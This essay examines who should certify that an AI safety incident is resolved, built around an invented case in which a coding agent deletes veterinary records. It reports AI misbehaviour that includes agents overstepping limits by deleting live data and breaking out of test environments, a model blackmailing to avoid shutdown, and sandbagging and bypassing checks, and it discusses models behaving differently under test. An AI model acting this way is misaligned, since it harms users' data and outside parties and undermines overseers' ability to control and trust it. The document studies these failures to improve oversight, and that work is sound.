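# Who should sign off that an AI safety incident is resolved

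## What closing an AI safety incident involves

An AI safety incident is an event in which an AI system does harm or breaks the rules its developer set for it. Companies handle these incidents much as they handle computer break-ins. Someone notices the problem, someone stops the damage, engineers look for the cause and change the system, and a person with the authority declares the incident resolved. This last step, called *closure* or sign-off, is the formal decision that an incident needs no further corrective work. It usually lets the company resume any model training, testing or sales it had paused. A *false closure* occurs when a company closes an incident while the cause is still present or relies on a fix that does not work. Lawmakers and standards bodies have written a good deal about how companies should report incidents, but rather little about who may close them.

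In an invented case, a frontier AI company, one of the few firms building the most capable general-purpose models, sells a coding agent, which writes and runs code on a customer's systems with little supervision. A chain of veterinary clinics asks the agent to clear out an old test database. The agent finds a password for the live database in a settings file, mistakes the live database for the test copy, and deletes the treatment records of 40,000 animals. Real cases are much like this. In April 2026, a coding agent wiped the live database and all the backups of PocketOS, a rental management platform (OECD, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, 2026).

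### What counts as an incident

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, drew up a definition of an AI incident that several others build on. Its *Name it to tame it* defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is an AI *hazard*.

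Definitions of an AI incident differ on whether near misses count. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, includes "near harm" events, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), whereas recent regulation tends towards narrower categories tied to harm. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that international aviation rules have long required investigators to examine near misses, without assigning blame.

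The disagreement involves three kinds of event, all present in the clinic case. The first is a harmful action by a model, in this case the deletion. The second is a failed safeguard. The company had built a prompt that should have asked a human before any bulk deletion, but it never appeared because the agent ran its command through a script. Fortune (2025) reported a real failure of this sort, in which an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database during a freeze meant to prevent any such change. The third is a dangerous behaviour found in testing. Suppose that four months earlier the company's testers had watched a pre-release version of the agent use a password nobody had given it, inside a simulated system with no real data. This event has no victim, and nobody outside the company is waiting for an answer, so it is the easiest of the three to close quietly.

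The law may not cover any of these cases. *California SB 53* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" for developers of the largest models. Three require actual harm: death or bodily injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk, which the statute defines as involving more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or more than a billion dollars of damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to elicit such deception. The lost veterinary records are therefore an incident under the OECD's definition but not California's, and the stolen password in the simulation is at most a hazard, but the company still has to decide what to do about both.

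### From detection to reopening

The *problem owner* is the team responsible for the system that failed, here the coding-agent product team. The *fixer* is whoever changes the system, usually engineers on that same team. A *verifier* tests whether the change works, and an *approver* has the authority to close the incident or refuse to close it. The people who bear the risk, including the clinics, the animals' owners, and every other customer whose live data the agent can reach, have no part in the process unless someone includes them.

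Even the problem owner can be hard to name. The PocketOS deletion, described in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, involved the coding tool Cursor, a model from Anthropic and a single call to the cloud provider Railway. Cursor's maker, Anthropic, Railway and PocketOS might each own part of the problem. The owner is easier to name in the clinic case because one company makes both the model and the agent.

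*Detection* comes when a receptionist opens an empty patient file and the complaint reaches the AI company's support desk. *Containment* follows within the hour, when the product team's on-call engineer disables the agent's deletion commands for all customers. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early incident-response framework for frontier models, separates containment, which limits the spread of an incident, from remediation, which addresses its root cause. Wrongful deletions stop once the commands are disabled, so outsiders can easily mistake containment for a fix. One defence is to give each stopgap an expiry date. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the examples of an emergency workaround that staff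 must remove within hours and a temporary one that lasts two weeks.

In *diagnosis*, the product team's engineers work out why the incident happened. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of agent incidents into system factors, such as training data; contextual factors, such as the tools and information the agent had; and cognitive errors, such as misunderstanding a request. The clinic case could involve all three: training that rewarded finishing the task, a live password left in a settings file, and a misread database name. To tell which mattered, investigators need the agent's activity logs and written reasoning, documentation of the system and access to it, and details of its tools, most of which the company holds. Even full access may not reveal the cause. Ezell and colleagues note that when an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively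 flattering, the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which could only suggest that several changes had combined to produce the problem, though each seemed beneficial alone.

The *fix* in the clinic case is to retrain the model to confirm which database it is in and to rebuild the prompt so that scripts cannot bypass it. Restoring the clinics' records from a backup is a separate job, which does not protect other customers from the same failure. *Verification* is checking whether the two changes work. Nelson and colleagues recommend that organisations fix root causes and check that the restoration is adequate before putting a system back into use.

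At *closure*, the approver reads the results and either signs or declines to. *Resumption*, when the product team turns the deletion commands back on, usually follows at once. But the company might bring the feature back for a few customers while the incident stays open, or close the incident by dropping the feature for good. *Reopening* is the stage companies most easily forget to plan for. If another customer loses a live table three weeks later, by a route that neither change covered, someone has to decide whether this is the old incident or a new one. A problem owner has some reason to prefer "new", since that leaves the first closure looking sound.

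One piece of software can perform most of these stages. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) presents a system in which an agent checks after every step whether its last action caused an incident, using rules written in advance. If it did, the agent contains and repairs the damage with its own tools, abandons the task, and writes a new rule to block similar plans in future. Across code agents, computer-use agents and agents acting in physical or simulated environments, the system detected more than 90% of incidents, and its repairs and new rules succeeded more than 95% of the time. The researchers acted as verifiers in the experiment, but in ordinary operation each new rule takes effect without anyone else checking or approving it. That may be tolerable when the incident is a misplaced file, but it is much less so when the incident involves 40,000 medical records.

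### Three judgements in one signature

Nelson and colleagues write that, as the final step of recovery, the "end of incident recovery is declared based on criteria", without naming who declares it. Elsewhere they give leadership a possible say over high-impact actions, such as shutting down a critical service, and advise responders to confirm with system owners that operations are back to normal. Neither passage settles who closes an incident, which is difficult to decide partly because closing one involves three judgements.

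The first is the factual claim that the fix works. For example, tests might show that the repaired agent makes wrongful deletions in one in 200,000 sessions, down from one in 4,000. Whoever makes this claim should have the skill and access to test it and no stake in the result.

The second is a value judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable. If customers run 50,000 sessions a day, the old rate meant about twelve wrongful deletions a day and the new one means one every four days. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the customers keep backups, how much harm a lost record can do (a missing allergy note can kill a dog), and how much everyone else gains from the agent. An engineer has no special standing to decide this, and the people who bear the risk, or someone accountable to them, have a better claim.

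The third is permission to resume work. Giving it requires authority over whether the system runs, which can come from a job title, a contract or a statute. A verifier can be right about the fix and still lack that authority.

The answers can differ. A fix can work as designed and still leave too much risk. An unproven fix may be acceptable if the agent can only touch test databases. An executive may withhold permission for reasons unrelated to the fault. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code through which developers can comply with the EU's AI Act, separates similar steps for the most serious risks: analysing the risk, determining whether it is acceptable, and deciding whether to proceed. The developer takes all three steps, but must state whether outside parties, including governments, have any influence on the last.

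Medicine divides this work among different bodies. O'Brien and colleagues describe what happened when drug companies paused COVID-19 vaccine trials after a participant fell ill. An independent safety board investigated and recommended whether to restart, stay stopped, or go slowly with more testing. Regulators then reviewed the recommendation and could ask for more information. The process is slow. AstraZeneca, for example, needed regulators in five countries to agree before it could continue one trial.

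Xiyue (2026), in *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident*, proposes a similar split for AI, in which the laboratory reaches a preliminary conclusion but does not certify its own account as final, technical experts assess what happened, and accountable officials decide which downsides society should accept. Xiyue offers this early proposal for criticism and has in mind events such as a model that produces a working cyberattack and seems to evade monitoring. Calling in officials over the veterinary records would be out of proportion. A deeper difficulty is that fact and value do not separate cleanly, because a verifier who decides how many sessions to run and which databases to include has already judged how much risk is worth looking for.

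### Reporting, investigation and release

Closing an incident is different from reporting it, which means telling an authority that it happened. Reporting has firm deadlines. California's law gives a developer 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York will require disclosure within 72 hours once its RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* by Pozza, Scott and White. Developers who sign the European code have between two and 15 days, depending on the harm. They must then send updates at least every four weeks until a serious incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

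A developer can meet all these deadlines while its agent continues to delete records. Under the European definition, an incident is "resolved" once the company has adopted corrective measures to rectify the harm, where possible, and to assess and mitigate the related risks. No one else has to find that the measures work, so the company's own action starts the 60-day period. California's Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports, but the reporting provisions include no step at which it or anyone else declares an incident over.

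Investigation is a separate step that aims to explain the incident. Investigators can establish why the agent chose the wrong database without fixing the fault. A company can also close an incident soundly without knowing the cause, for instance by permanently removing the agent's access to live data.

Approving a new model involves considering everything it might do, whereas closing an incident concerns one past failure. In practice, one decision often does both. Suppose the AI company never formally closes the clinic incident. Six weeks later it releases a successor model, notes in the accompanying document that wrongful deletions are now rarer, and withdraws the old version. Whoever approved the release has accepted the remaining risk and let the work resume, and so has implicitly closed the incident, perhaps based on one paragraph in a very long file. California requires large developers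 to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments with each new frontier model and to state how far outside evaluators took part, but these summaries need not mention a fault well short of catastrophe.

### Who might sign

Inside a frontier AI company, the candidates beyond the product team are the safety team, which tests models and safeguards, and the board of directors, which oversees the executives. Outside evaluators are companies and non-profits that test models, generally with whatever access the developer grants them. Government testing institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, employ technical experts. The chairs who drafted the European Commission's chapter remark that the British institute has no regulation to enforce. Regulators, such as the EU's AI Office, have legal duties to enforce, but the same chairs warned in 2025 that the office needed many more specialists.

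In the clinic case, it is not obvious who should be allowed to close the incident. The product team understands the agent best, but it also has the strongest wish to put it back on sale. The clinics have the most to lose and cannot read the logs. A regulator could insist on an answer but might not have the staff to check it.

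## What has to be shown before a problem counts as fixed

Whoever closes an incident accepts that the fix works, which can mean three things. The weakest claim is that the same event cannot recur. In the clinic case, this means the agent will not delete that clinic chain's records again by running that script. A stronger claim is that the cause is gone, so the agent no longer mistakes live databases for test copies anywhere. The strongest is that related failures are also unlikely. If training rewarded finishing the task almost regardless of the harm it caused, the agent might also overwrite a backup or switch off a security check, and teaching it to recognise live databases would not prevent those failures.

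Each claim needs its own evidence. To show that the event cannot recur, the engineers can recreate the original situation and run the repaired agent in it or, better, install a block on bulk deletion that works regardless of what the model does. To show that the cause is gone, they need a diagnosis and an experiment that supports it. The failure should return when they restore the suspected cause and stop when they remove it, across many different databases. To show that related failures are unlikely, they need to test situations in which nobody has yet seen a failure, chosen by someone with a good idea of what else the same cause could do. These tests cannot rule out related failures entirely, because nobody can test every situation.

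### How often software fixes fail

Software engineers have faced this problem for decades, though they can read the faulty code. Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for security flaws, draws a distinction close to the one above. In *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*, Stone (2021) calls a patch "correct" if it stops all exploitation of a flaw, and "comprehensive" if it applies the fix everywhere the flaw's variants occur. Stone found that software makers often block only the route used in the sample attack they received, which supports only the weakest claim. One 2019 patch for Internet Explorer failed to block even that route, and the sample code still worked afterwards.

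Stone studied zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before the maker has a fix. Of the 24 that defenders detected in 2020, six were closely related to flaws already public. The proportion was higher in 2022. Stone (2022) counted at least nine variants of patched flaws among 18 zero-days in the first half of the year, and Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) counted 17 variants of previously reported flaws among 41 for the full year. These are shares of successful attacks, and attackers look for weak patches, so the figures don't measure how often patches fail. They do include a fix that was later undone, a kind of failure that is easy to overlook at closure. Engineers fixed a bug in WebKit, the engine inside Apple's Safari browser, in 2013, but a later change undid the fix in 2016, and attackers were using the bug by 2022. Because later changes can undo a fix, the tests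 used to confirm it have to keep running after closure.

*How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011), the classic source on how often fixes fail, sampled repairs to bugs that had surfaced after release in four large operating systems. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the repairs were wrong and affected users. For concurrency bugs, which depend on the timing of several processes running at once, the figure was 39%. About 27% of the wrong fixes came from developers who had never touched the files before, which is a reason not to assume that someone unfamiliar with the system will judge a repair best.

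Newer figures for failed fixes depend on how thoroughly researchers checked. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (Qi, Li and Wang, 2026) examined 25,113 vulnerabilities in open-source software and found records of an incomplete first fix for 641 and of a first fix that introduced a new bug for 119, together about 3%. This counts only failures that somebody noticed and recorded. *x.js* (Afonso, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) instead ran known attacks against patched versions of packages for Node.js, a system that runs JavaScript on servers. Of the patches for 947 vulnerabilities, 812 blocked the attack, 94 did not, and 41 could not be tested because the patched version would not install or had disappeared. About one in ten testable patches therefore failed this minimal test. Some of the 94 may be cases where the researchers tested the wrong version, because they had to pick a candidate from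 the project's history when no advisory named the patched one. However, the 812 successes show only that each patch stops one particular attack.

Fixes may be improving over time. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (2025) describes a gradual decline in incomplete security fixes in the Linux kernel, although new cases still appear. For ordinary software, I estimate that between one in ten and one in four fixes are defective.

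### Why AI models are harder to fix

Qi and colleagues describe a Linux flaw for which the first patch set an upper limit on a count but still allowed negative values, which passed the check. Eighteen days later, a second patch changed the variable's type. Anyone who reads the two patches can see why the first was not enough.

A neural network's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that training adjusts together, so engineers cannot find a single line of code that caused the mistaken deletion. Retraining to remove the mistake may also change other behaviour. It is therefore hard to show that the cause is gone. Ruling out related failures is harder still, because an agent accepts almost any instruction in almost any setting and nobody can list all the similar cases. Developers mostly run the model many times and count failures instead.

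### What a run of clean tests shows

If a repaired agent completes *n* independent test runs without a failure, a tester can put a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n* on its failure rate. An agent that fails in a fraction *p* of runs has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of completing all *n* without a failure. That chance falls to 5% when *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and it is lower at higher failure rates. The upper bound is about 1% after 300 clean runs and 0.1% after 3,000.

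These bounds still leave room for rare failures. A behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 runs has about a 74% chance of not appearing in 300 trials (0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74). The unrepaired clinic agent, which wrongly deleted data in one session in 4,000, would pass the same 300 trials about 93% of the time, so a clean result would hardly distinguish a good fix from no fix. To show with 95% confidence that the new rate is below one in 200,000, the company would need 600,000 clean sessions, or twelve days of its entire customer traffic.

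Testers can save effort by choosing situations where failure is more likely, such as databases with confusing names, but the failure rate they measure will then differ from the rate in ordinary use. Repeating the same scenarios can also weaken the evidence. Sixty clean runs give an upper bound of about 5% on the failure rate if the runs are independent. If they consist of twelve scenarios run five times each, and each scenario always turns out the same way, the bound is about 22%. Testing one patch after another raises the chance that a useless one will pass. If a system fails 1% of the time and a team tries ten useless patches in turn, testing each with 300 runs, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

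Running a test more times cannot help if it differs from real use in a way that matters. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure computer code, which is known to make models misbehave on unrelated subjects. They then tried to repair the model with 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. On standard questions, such as how to make a quick buck, bad answers fell almost to zero. When the prompt also asked for the answer in a format resembling the insecure code, the rate was about ten times as high, at 0.41%. The original model gave no bad answers. The gap was much wider when the researchers mixed good and bad examples from the start. With insecure code making up 20% of the mixture, fewer than 0.4% of answers to the standard questions were bad, compared with 22.3% when the prompt asked for the coding format.

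The bound also fails if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. Clean runs then show only how it behaves under test. The usual worry is that models behave better when they detect a test, but they can also behave worse.

### Anthropic's replication tests

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository for Python software, and 15 outside machines installed it. Anthropic had at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but in the assessment it also blamed the models for being reckless and for interpreting evidence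 in ways that favoured carrying on.

To see whether newer models would do the same, Anthropic built simulated versions of the exercise. An AI auditor set up a task on an imitation internet that the model could complete only by going outside the permitted targets. The researchers counted the runs in which the model did something severely harmful at least once, such as hacking an outside company, publishing malicious software, posing as someone else or tricking a person. The share was 82% over 150 runs for Claude Mythos 5, and 31% and 33% for two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

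Anthropic had doubts about these numbers. The auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed environment would produce, and nobody knows how often real users create such conditions. Besides, in every harmful run the model treated the situation as fake in some way, and it was fake. The simulation cannot show whether the newer models would stop if the targets were real, or whether they conclude that nothing is real whenever a task is otherwise impossible, which is roughly what went wrong in the original incident.

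The choice of comparison also matters, because much of the apparent improvement comes from measuring against the worst performer. Two older models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, scored 21% and 22% on the same test, lower than either of the newer ones, even though Opus 4.7 and an early version of Opus 4.6 had attacked real systems in the incidents. Anthropic cautions against ranking its models finely on this evidence. The results were more encouraging in a second scenario, which tempted models to break out of a sealed computing environment. The rate of attempts fell from 59% for Mythos 5 to 15% for Opus 5 and zero for Mythos 5.1.

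The researchers did not find a single root cause. One contributor seems to be the absence of training exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. Anthropic left these exercises out of the final Mythos 5, partly because employees found the version without them more usable, and now considers that a mistake. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers gave a half-trained copy of the model more of these exercises. Its average score for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, fell from about 5.2 to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. This is the right sort of experiment for testing a cause, and the result suggests that the missing exercises explain part of the problem.

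The replication results don't establish any of the three claims. The best support for saying that the same event cannot recur comes from cutting test environments off from the internet. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. Nobody can show that the cause is gone without knowing what it was. Related failures occur in nearly a third of runs, so they can't be called unlikely unless the simulation is badly misleading. The results support only the narrower claim that two newer models do this less often than Mythos 5 in one kind of test.

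### Tests that the fixer has not seen

Anthropic has since made these scenarios a standard part of its testing before release. That is sensible, but it also gives engineers a target, and an earlier experiment at the company shows what can result.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to reduce Claude's misbehaviour on a test made up of fictional dilemmas, where it could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well, but misbehaviour on the test fell only from 22% to 15%. Training on answers that also reasoned about ethics brought it down to about 3%, and a larger set of such answers to about 1%. Training on lookalike cases did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations, even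 though the problem looked close to solved on the original test. The researchers call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to remove it.

The team got better results with a quite different remedy, training the model on conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. This matched the best result on the original test with about one twenty-eighth of the data, and it also improved results on the wider audit.

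In practice, a fix needs held-out tests, which the people making the fix neither saw nor trained on. In the clinic case, someone outside the product team might write new tasks with unfamiliar database names and different tools, and keep them back until the team says it has finished. Once the engineers have studied the failures and adjusted the model in response, the next round needs new tasks. Narrow faults are an exception. Kutasov and colleagues think it reasonable to train directly against, say, one specific trick for getting round a model's rules. Doing so is enough if the company claims only to have stopped that trick.

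### Finding out why the model did it

The right fix also depends on why the model acted as it did. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on "model forensics", gives the example of a model that deletes the code monitoring it. If the model was confused, perhaps trying to make the system faster, a simple filter that holds destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough. If it meant to escape oversight, it will find a way around the filter, and the company needs stronger and more expensive protection. Both models might pass the same test on the day the filter is installed.

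Researchers replayed parts of each transcript from Anthropic's incidents with small changes to see what altered the model's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but believed the attack was authorised. In the unchanged replay, it went on to engage with the real site about 69% of the time. A banner saying that access was not permitted cut this to about 23%, nearly all of which was only reading. A firm note from the operator cut it to zero. For this model, clear statements of what is permitted look like a promising fix.

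Claude Mythos 5 responded differently. Stronger signs that the internet was real made it much more likely to say so in its written reasoning, but hardly changed what it did. A reminder of the permitted targets stopped it 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three steps earlier. A verifier who tested the reminder only right after inserting it would have greatly overestimated how well it worked.

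Investigators should not assume the worst about alarming behaviour. The forensics essay lists ten cases that turned out to have more innocent explanations. In one, DeepSeek R1 deliberately did badly on a mathematics test, apparently because it interpreted a document about the consequences of scoring too well as an instruction to underperform. Retraining it to be less deceptive might have targeted a problem it didn't have.

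Motives are hard to establish because many different motives could explain the same behaviour. The essay describes an investigation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model that was supposed to fix a backlog of coding errors before saving its work but bypassed the check in 13% of runs. The researchers guessed that it was avoiding effort and predicted that it would cheat less when there were fewer errors to fix, which it did. They then let it choose how closely a reviewer would look at its work. It did not choose the narrower review more often after cheating, so they concluded that it was lazy but found no good evidence that it intended to deceive. They add that they could easily be wrong, because the model may have recognised the test.

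All of this work depends on being able to rerun the incident. At a minimum, the company must have kept the full transcript and a copy of the files as they stood at the time. If the agent was interacting with live outside services, investigators may also have to simulate those services' responses.

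## Separation of duties and the kinds of independence

A held-out test works only if one group makes the fix and another keeps the test. Accountants have long divided work this way under a rule called *separation of duties* (or segregation of duties), which says that no one person or unit may both carry out a sensitive action and approve it. In an accounts department, usually one person authorises a payment, another controls the bank account, a third records the payment in the ledger, and a fourth compares the ledger with the bank's statement.

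A clerk who approves bills, pays them, records them and checks that the books balance can invent a supplier and bill the company for printer ink without anyone else's help. If four people do these jobs, the fraud works only if someone else joins in or is careless. A second person can also catch honest mistakes. If one fix in ten is defective and a checker misses one defective fix in five, only one fix in 50 is both defective and approved. But this holds only if the checker misses one in five of the faults that the fixer missed, and a checker with the same training and tools as the fixer may miss far more.

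Separation of duties is much older than modern accounting. Officials of the medieval English Exchequer recorded payments on notched sticks, which they split lengthwise so that each party kept half and neither could alter the sum alone. In 1987 David Clark and David Wilson proposed building the principle into business software. Under their basic rule, a person who certifies a procedure for changing a company's data may not run it.

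Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore for the British merchant bank Barings, also ran the office that settled and recorded the trades. He hid losses in an error account until they reached £827 million, and the bank collapsed in February 1995. In 1994, Barings' internal auditors had recommended splitting the two jobs.

The simplest form of separation of duties needs only two people. In many banks, one employee enters a large transfer and a second releases it, and the software blocks the same login from doing both. Similarly, at software companies, an engineer proposes a code change, and the system blocks it from the product until someone else approves it. The rule usually has an emergency exception, which suits incident response. One on-call engineer should be able to switch off the clinic agent's deletion commands, but switching them back on can wait for a second person's approval.

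Requiring a second person's approval catches mistakes and makes it harder for one person to sabotage the work. It helps much less when the whole team wants the same outcome. For example, an engineer who rebuilds an agent's confirmation prompt can get approval from a colleague who has the same manager and the same deadline.

### Organisational, financial and technical independence

Engineers mostly take their definitions of independence from IEEE 1012, a standard on verification and validation from the engineers' association IEEE (2025). In *independent* verification and validation, a separate team checks whether a system meets its requirements and suits its purpose. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describe independence as the team's freedom to operate without interference or restraint. IEEE 1012 divides independence into three kinds.

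*Organisational independence*, which the standard calls "managerial" independence, means that people outside both the development team and the project's management are responsible for the checking. They choose what to examine, how and when, and can report their findings without the developers' permission. For incident closure, this means the reviewer does not report to the problem owner, and the problem owner cannot dismiss, promote or overrule the reviewer.

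*Financial independence* in IEEE 1012 means that someone other than the developer controls the budget for the checking, so the developer cannot end an awkward test by spending the funds elsewhere. Independent checking can be cut even without bad faith. The National Academies note that tight deadlines and budgets can push managers to cut it, although large changes made to meet a critical deadline call for more of it. A protected budget is not enough for closing an incident, because the reviewer might still own shares in the company or hope for another contract. A stricter test is that the reviewer's income depends neither on the verdict nor on the goodwill of the party under review.

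*Technical independence* means that the checkers took no part in the development, form their own understanding of the problem and use their own tools. IEEE 1012 lets them share some tools with the developers, such as an expensive simulator, if they test those tools first. Technically independent reviewers of a repaired AI model use their own tests, data and analysis, not those of the people who repaired it.

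The standard describes a "classical" form, in which the checkers have all three kinds of independence in full, and also some weaker forms. In the "integrated" form, the checkers work alongside the developers and give up some technical independence for quicker feedback. In the "internal" form, the developer's own employees check the system, though not the ones who built it, and all three kinds of independence are weaker.

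Each kind can exist without the other two. In the clinic case, an audit unit that reports to the AI company's board is organisationally independent of the product team. If its staff own company shares and only rerun the product team's tests, it is neither financially nor technically independent. A professor who spends a year with the product team on a university salary, and wants neither a job nor a grant from the company, is financially independent. But the professor lacks the other two kinds if the head of the product team sets the tasks, can overrule the findings and supplies the tests. A tester employed by the product team who writes new database tasks and analyses the raw logs from scratch is technically independent, even if the head of the product team decides the tester's bonus.

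### What an independent reviewer can still lack

An independent reviewer may be incompetent. The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019), a guide to reviewing industrial safety systems, treats the assessor's competence as a separate requirement. It warns that the most serious failings tend to be in areas nobody has addressed, and that people working beyond their experience often don't know what they are missing. A law firm could be entirely independent of the AI company and still not notice that a human typed the command in every test of the new prompt, when the original failure came from a script. Reviewers who are both competent and independent are also hard to find, since most people who understand the coding agent work for the company or used to.

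A competent outsider may not have *access*. A laboratory that can use only the public version of the agent, without logs or the original files, can count wrongful deletions in its own tests but can't establish why the first one happened. The review may also lack *transparency* if the company can keep a damning report private. A company that releases all its own tests lets others look for mistakes, but publishing results doesn't make a reviewer independent.

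Even a reviewer with all of these may lack the *authority to refuse*. If the product team can reopen the feature over the reviewer's objection, the reviewer is only an adviser. A verifier may not need this authority, but an approver does.

### Rules that set the degree of independence

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, requires assessors to be more independent as the possible harm increases. Sammarco and Fries (2003), in *Programmable Electronic Mining Systems*, adapted it for mining equipment, using three "safety integrity levels" (SILs). For SIL 1, where a failure might cause an injury that needs no emergency treatment, they recommend an *independent person*, who has no direct responsibility for the work under review. For SIL 2, where a failure might cause a serious injury, they recommend an independent person or an *independent department*, separate from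 the departments that did the work. For SIL 3, where the injury might be life-threatening, they advise against relying on an independent person and recommend a department or a *third party*, with separate management and resources. IEC 61508 also has a fourth level, which only an independent organisation may assess.

Sammarco and Fries allow the third party to be a division or subsidiary of the same company, if it is separate enough. Omron, which makes industrial controls, cites a note in IEC 61508 that also allows this, but adds that some companies have to look outside the company even to find an independent person.

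Two of the mining recommendations apply directly to AI incidents. Sammarco and Fries list reasons to want more independence than the SIL alone would suggest, including complexity, new technology, and a lack of experience or service history with similar designs. Frontier AI models usually have all of these. Sammarco and Fries also recommend the same degree of independence for follow-up assessments of modifications and fixes, so a system that needed a third-party assessment before it first went into use needs another after a repair.

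The assessors can accept the system, accept it with qualifications or reject it, but The 61508 Association describes this verdict as a recommendation. It also suggests that if an assessment makes the project team defensive, the assessor may need to be less critical and more helpful. That is good advice for finding faults early, but awkward for an assessor who may have to reject the system.

Not every industry uses a graded rule. According to ABB, an engineering company, the related standard for chemical plants and other process industries, IEC 61511, does not tie independence to the consequences of failure and is less strict about separating departments. Even where the graded rule applies, companies may notice it too late. Intertek's *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026) describes organisations that discover the problem near the end of a project, when the assessors already work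 inside the delivery team. Intertek sells independent assessments, so it has a commercial interest in warning about this.

The Institute of Internal Auditors, an international professional body, sorts people by role in its three lines model, revised in 2020. The first line is the managers and staff who provide a product and manage its risks. The second line offers expertise on those risks, monitors them and challenges the first. The third is internal audit, which answers to the board and should have unrestricted access to the people and data it needs. The clinic agent's product team belongs to the first line and the company's safety team probably to the second. But the institute treats the second line as part of management and lets companies combine it with the first, so second-line approval may come from someone who has the same boss as the person who made the fix. Internal audit has a better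 claim to organisational independence, but few internal auditors know how to test a neural network.

Banks face a problem closer to that of AI because they use statistical models to make decisions such as who gets a loan. In 2011, US regulators asked banks to subject these models to "effective challenge", meaning criticism from objective, informed people who can get the model changed. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's version of that text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024), bases effective challenge on incentives, competence and influence. Validators should generally have no stake in whether a model passes, and they should have explicit authority to challenge its developers. A bank can demonstrate their influence by pointing to models it changed in response to their criticism. If validators find significant deficiencies, the bank should not use the model, or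 should use it only under very tight constraints, until it resolves them.

The same guidance describes independence as "not an end in itself". It allows developers to do some of the validation if an independent party critically reviews their work and does further checks. This seems right for AI incidents too. The product team should test its own fix because it knows where to look, but its tests should not be the only ones.

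The 2011 guidance, often known as SR 11-7, is no longer in force. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, announced its replacement on 17 April 2026. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps effective challenge, which still depends on expertise, "sufficient independence" and the standing to bring about change. However, it ties the quality of validation to the rigour of the review rather than to how the bank organises its risk management. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, so it would not cover a bank's use of a system like the clinic agent. The OCC says the regulators plan to ask for information on how banks use such systems.

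US medical device makers also have more freedom than they used to in choosing who reviews a design. The Food and Drug Administration formerly required every formal design review to include someone without direct responsibility for the design stage under review, though even a colleague in the same department could fill that role. Since 2 February 2026 the agency has instead applied the international standard ISO 13485, under which the reviewers must include representatives of the functions concerned and other specialists. The standard's design-review clause does not explicitly require an uninvolved reviewer, although the standard still bars internal auditors from auditing their own work.

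### How auditors check that a weakness is gone

The closest precedent for independent sign-off comes from financial auditing. A *material weakness* is a flaw in a company's financial controls serious enough that a significant error in its accounts could go unnoticed. When a company says it has fixed one, its auditor can report on whether the weakness still exists. These reports are covered by *AS 6115*, a standard from the PCAOB, which oversees auditors of US public companies.

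Management must identify the controls that are supposed to have fixed the weakness, state the objective those controls should meet, and assert in writing that the weakness no longer exists as of a particular date. It must also supply evidence, or the auditor cannot complete the engagement. Before any testing, management and the auditor must agree that meeting the objective would remove the weakness. This stops management from setting an easier target, such as showing that staff have attended a training course.

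The auditor must then test both whether the controls would work if people followed them and whether they work in practice. Some of these tests have to wait. A control over the quarterly accounts, for example, can usually be tested only at the end of a quarter. For some weaknesses the auditor must also check the resulting figures. If the company used to miscalculate how many customers would fail to pay, the auditor would ordinarily test both the new procedure and its estimate. In the clinic case, this would mean checking that the rebuilt prompt appears before bulk deletions, including those run by scripts, and that the customers' records are still there.

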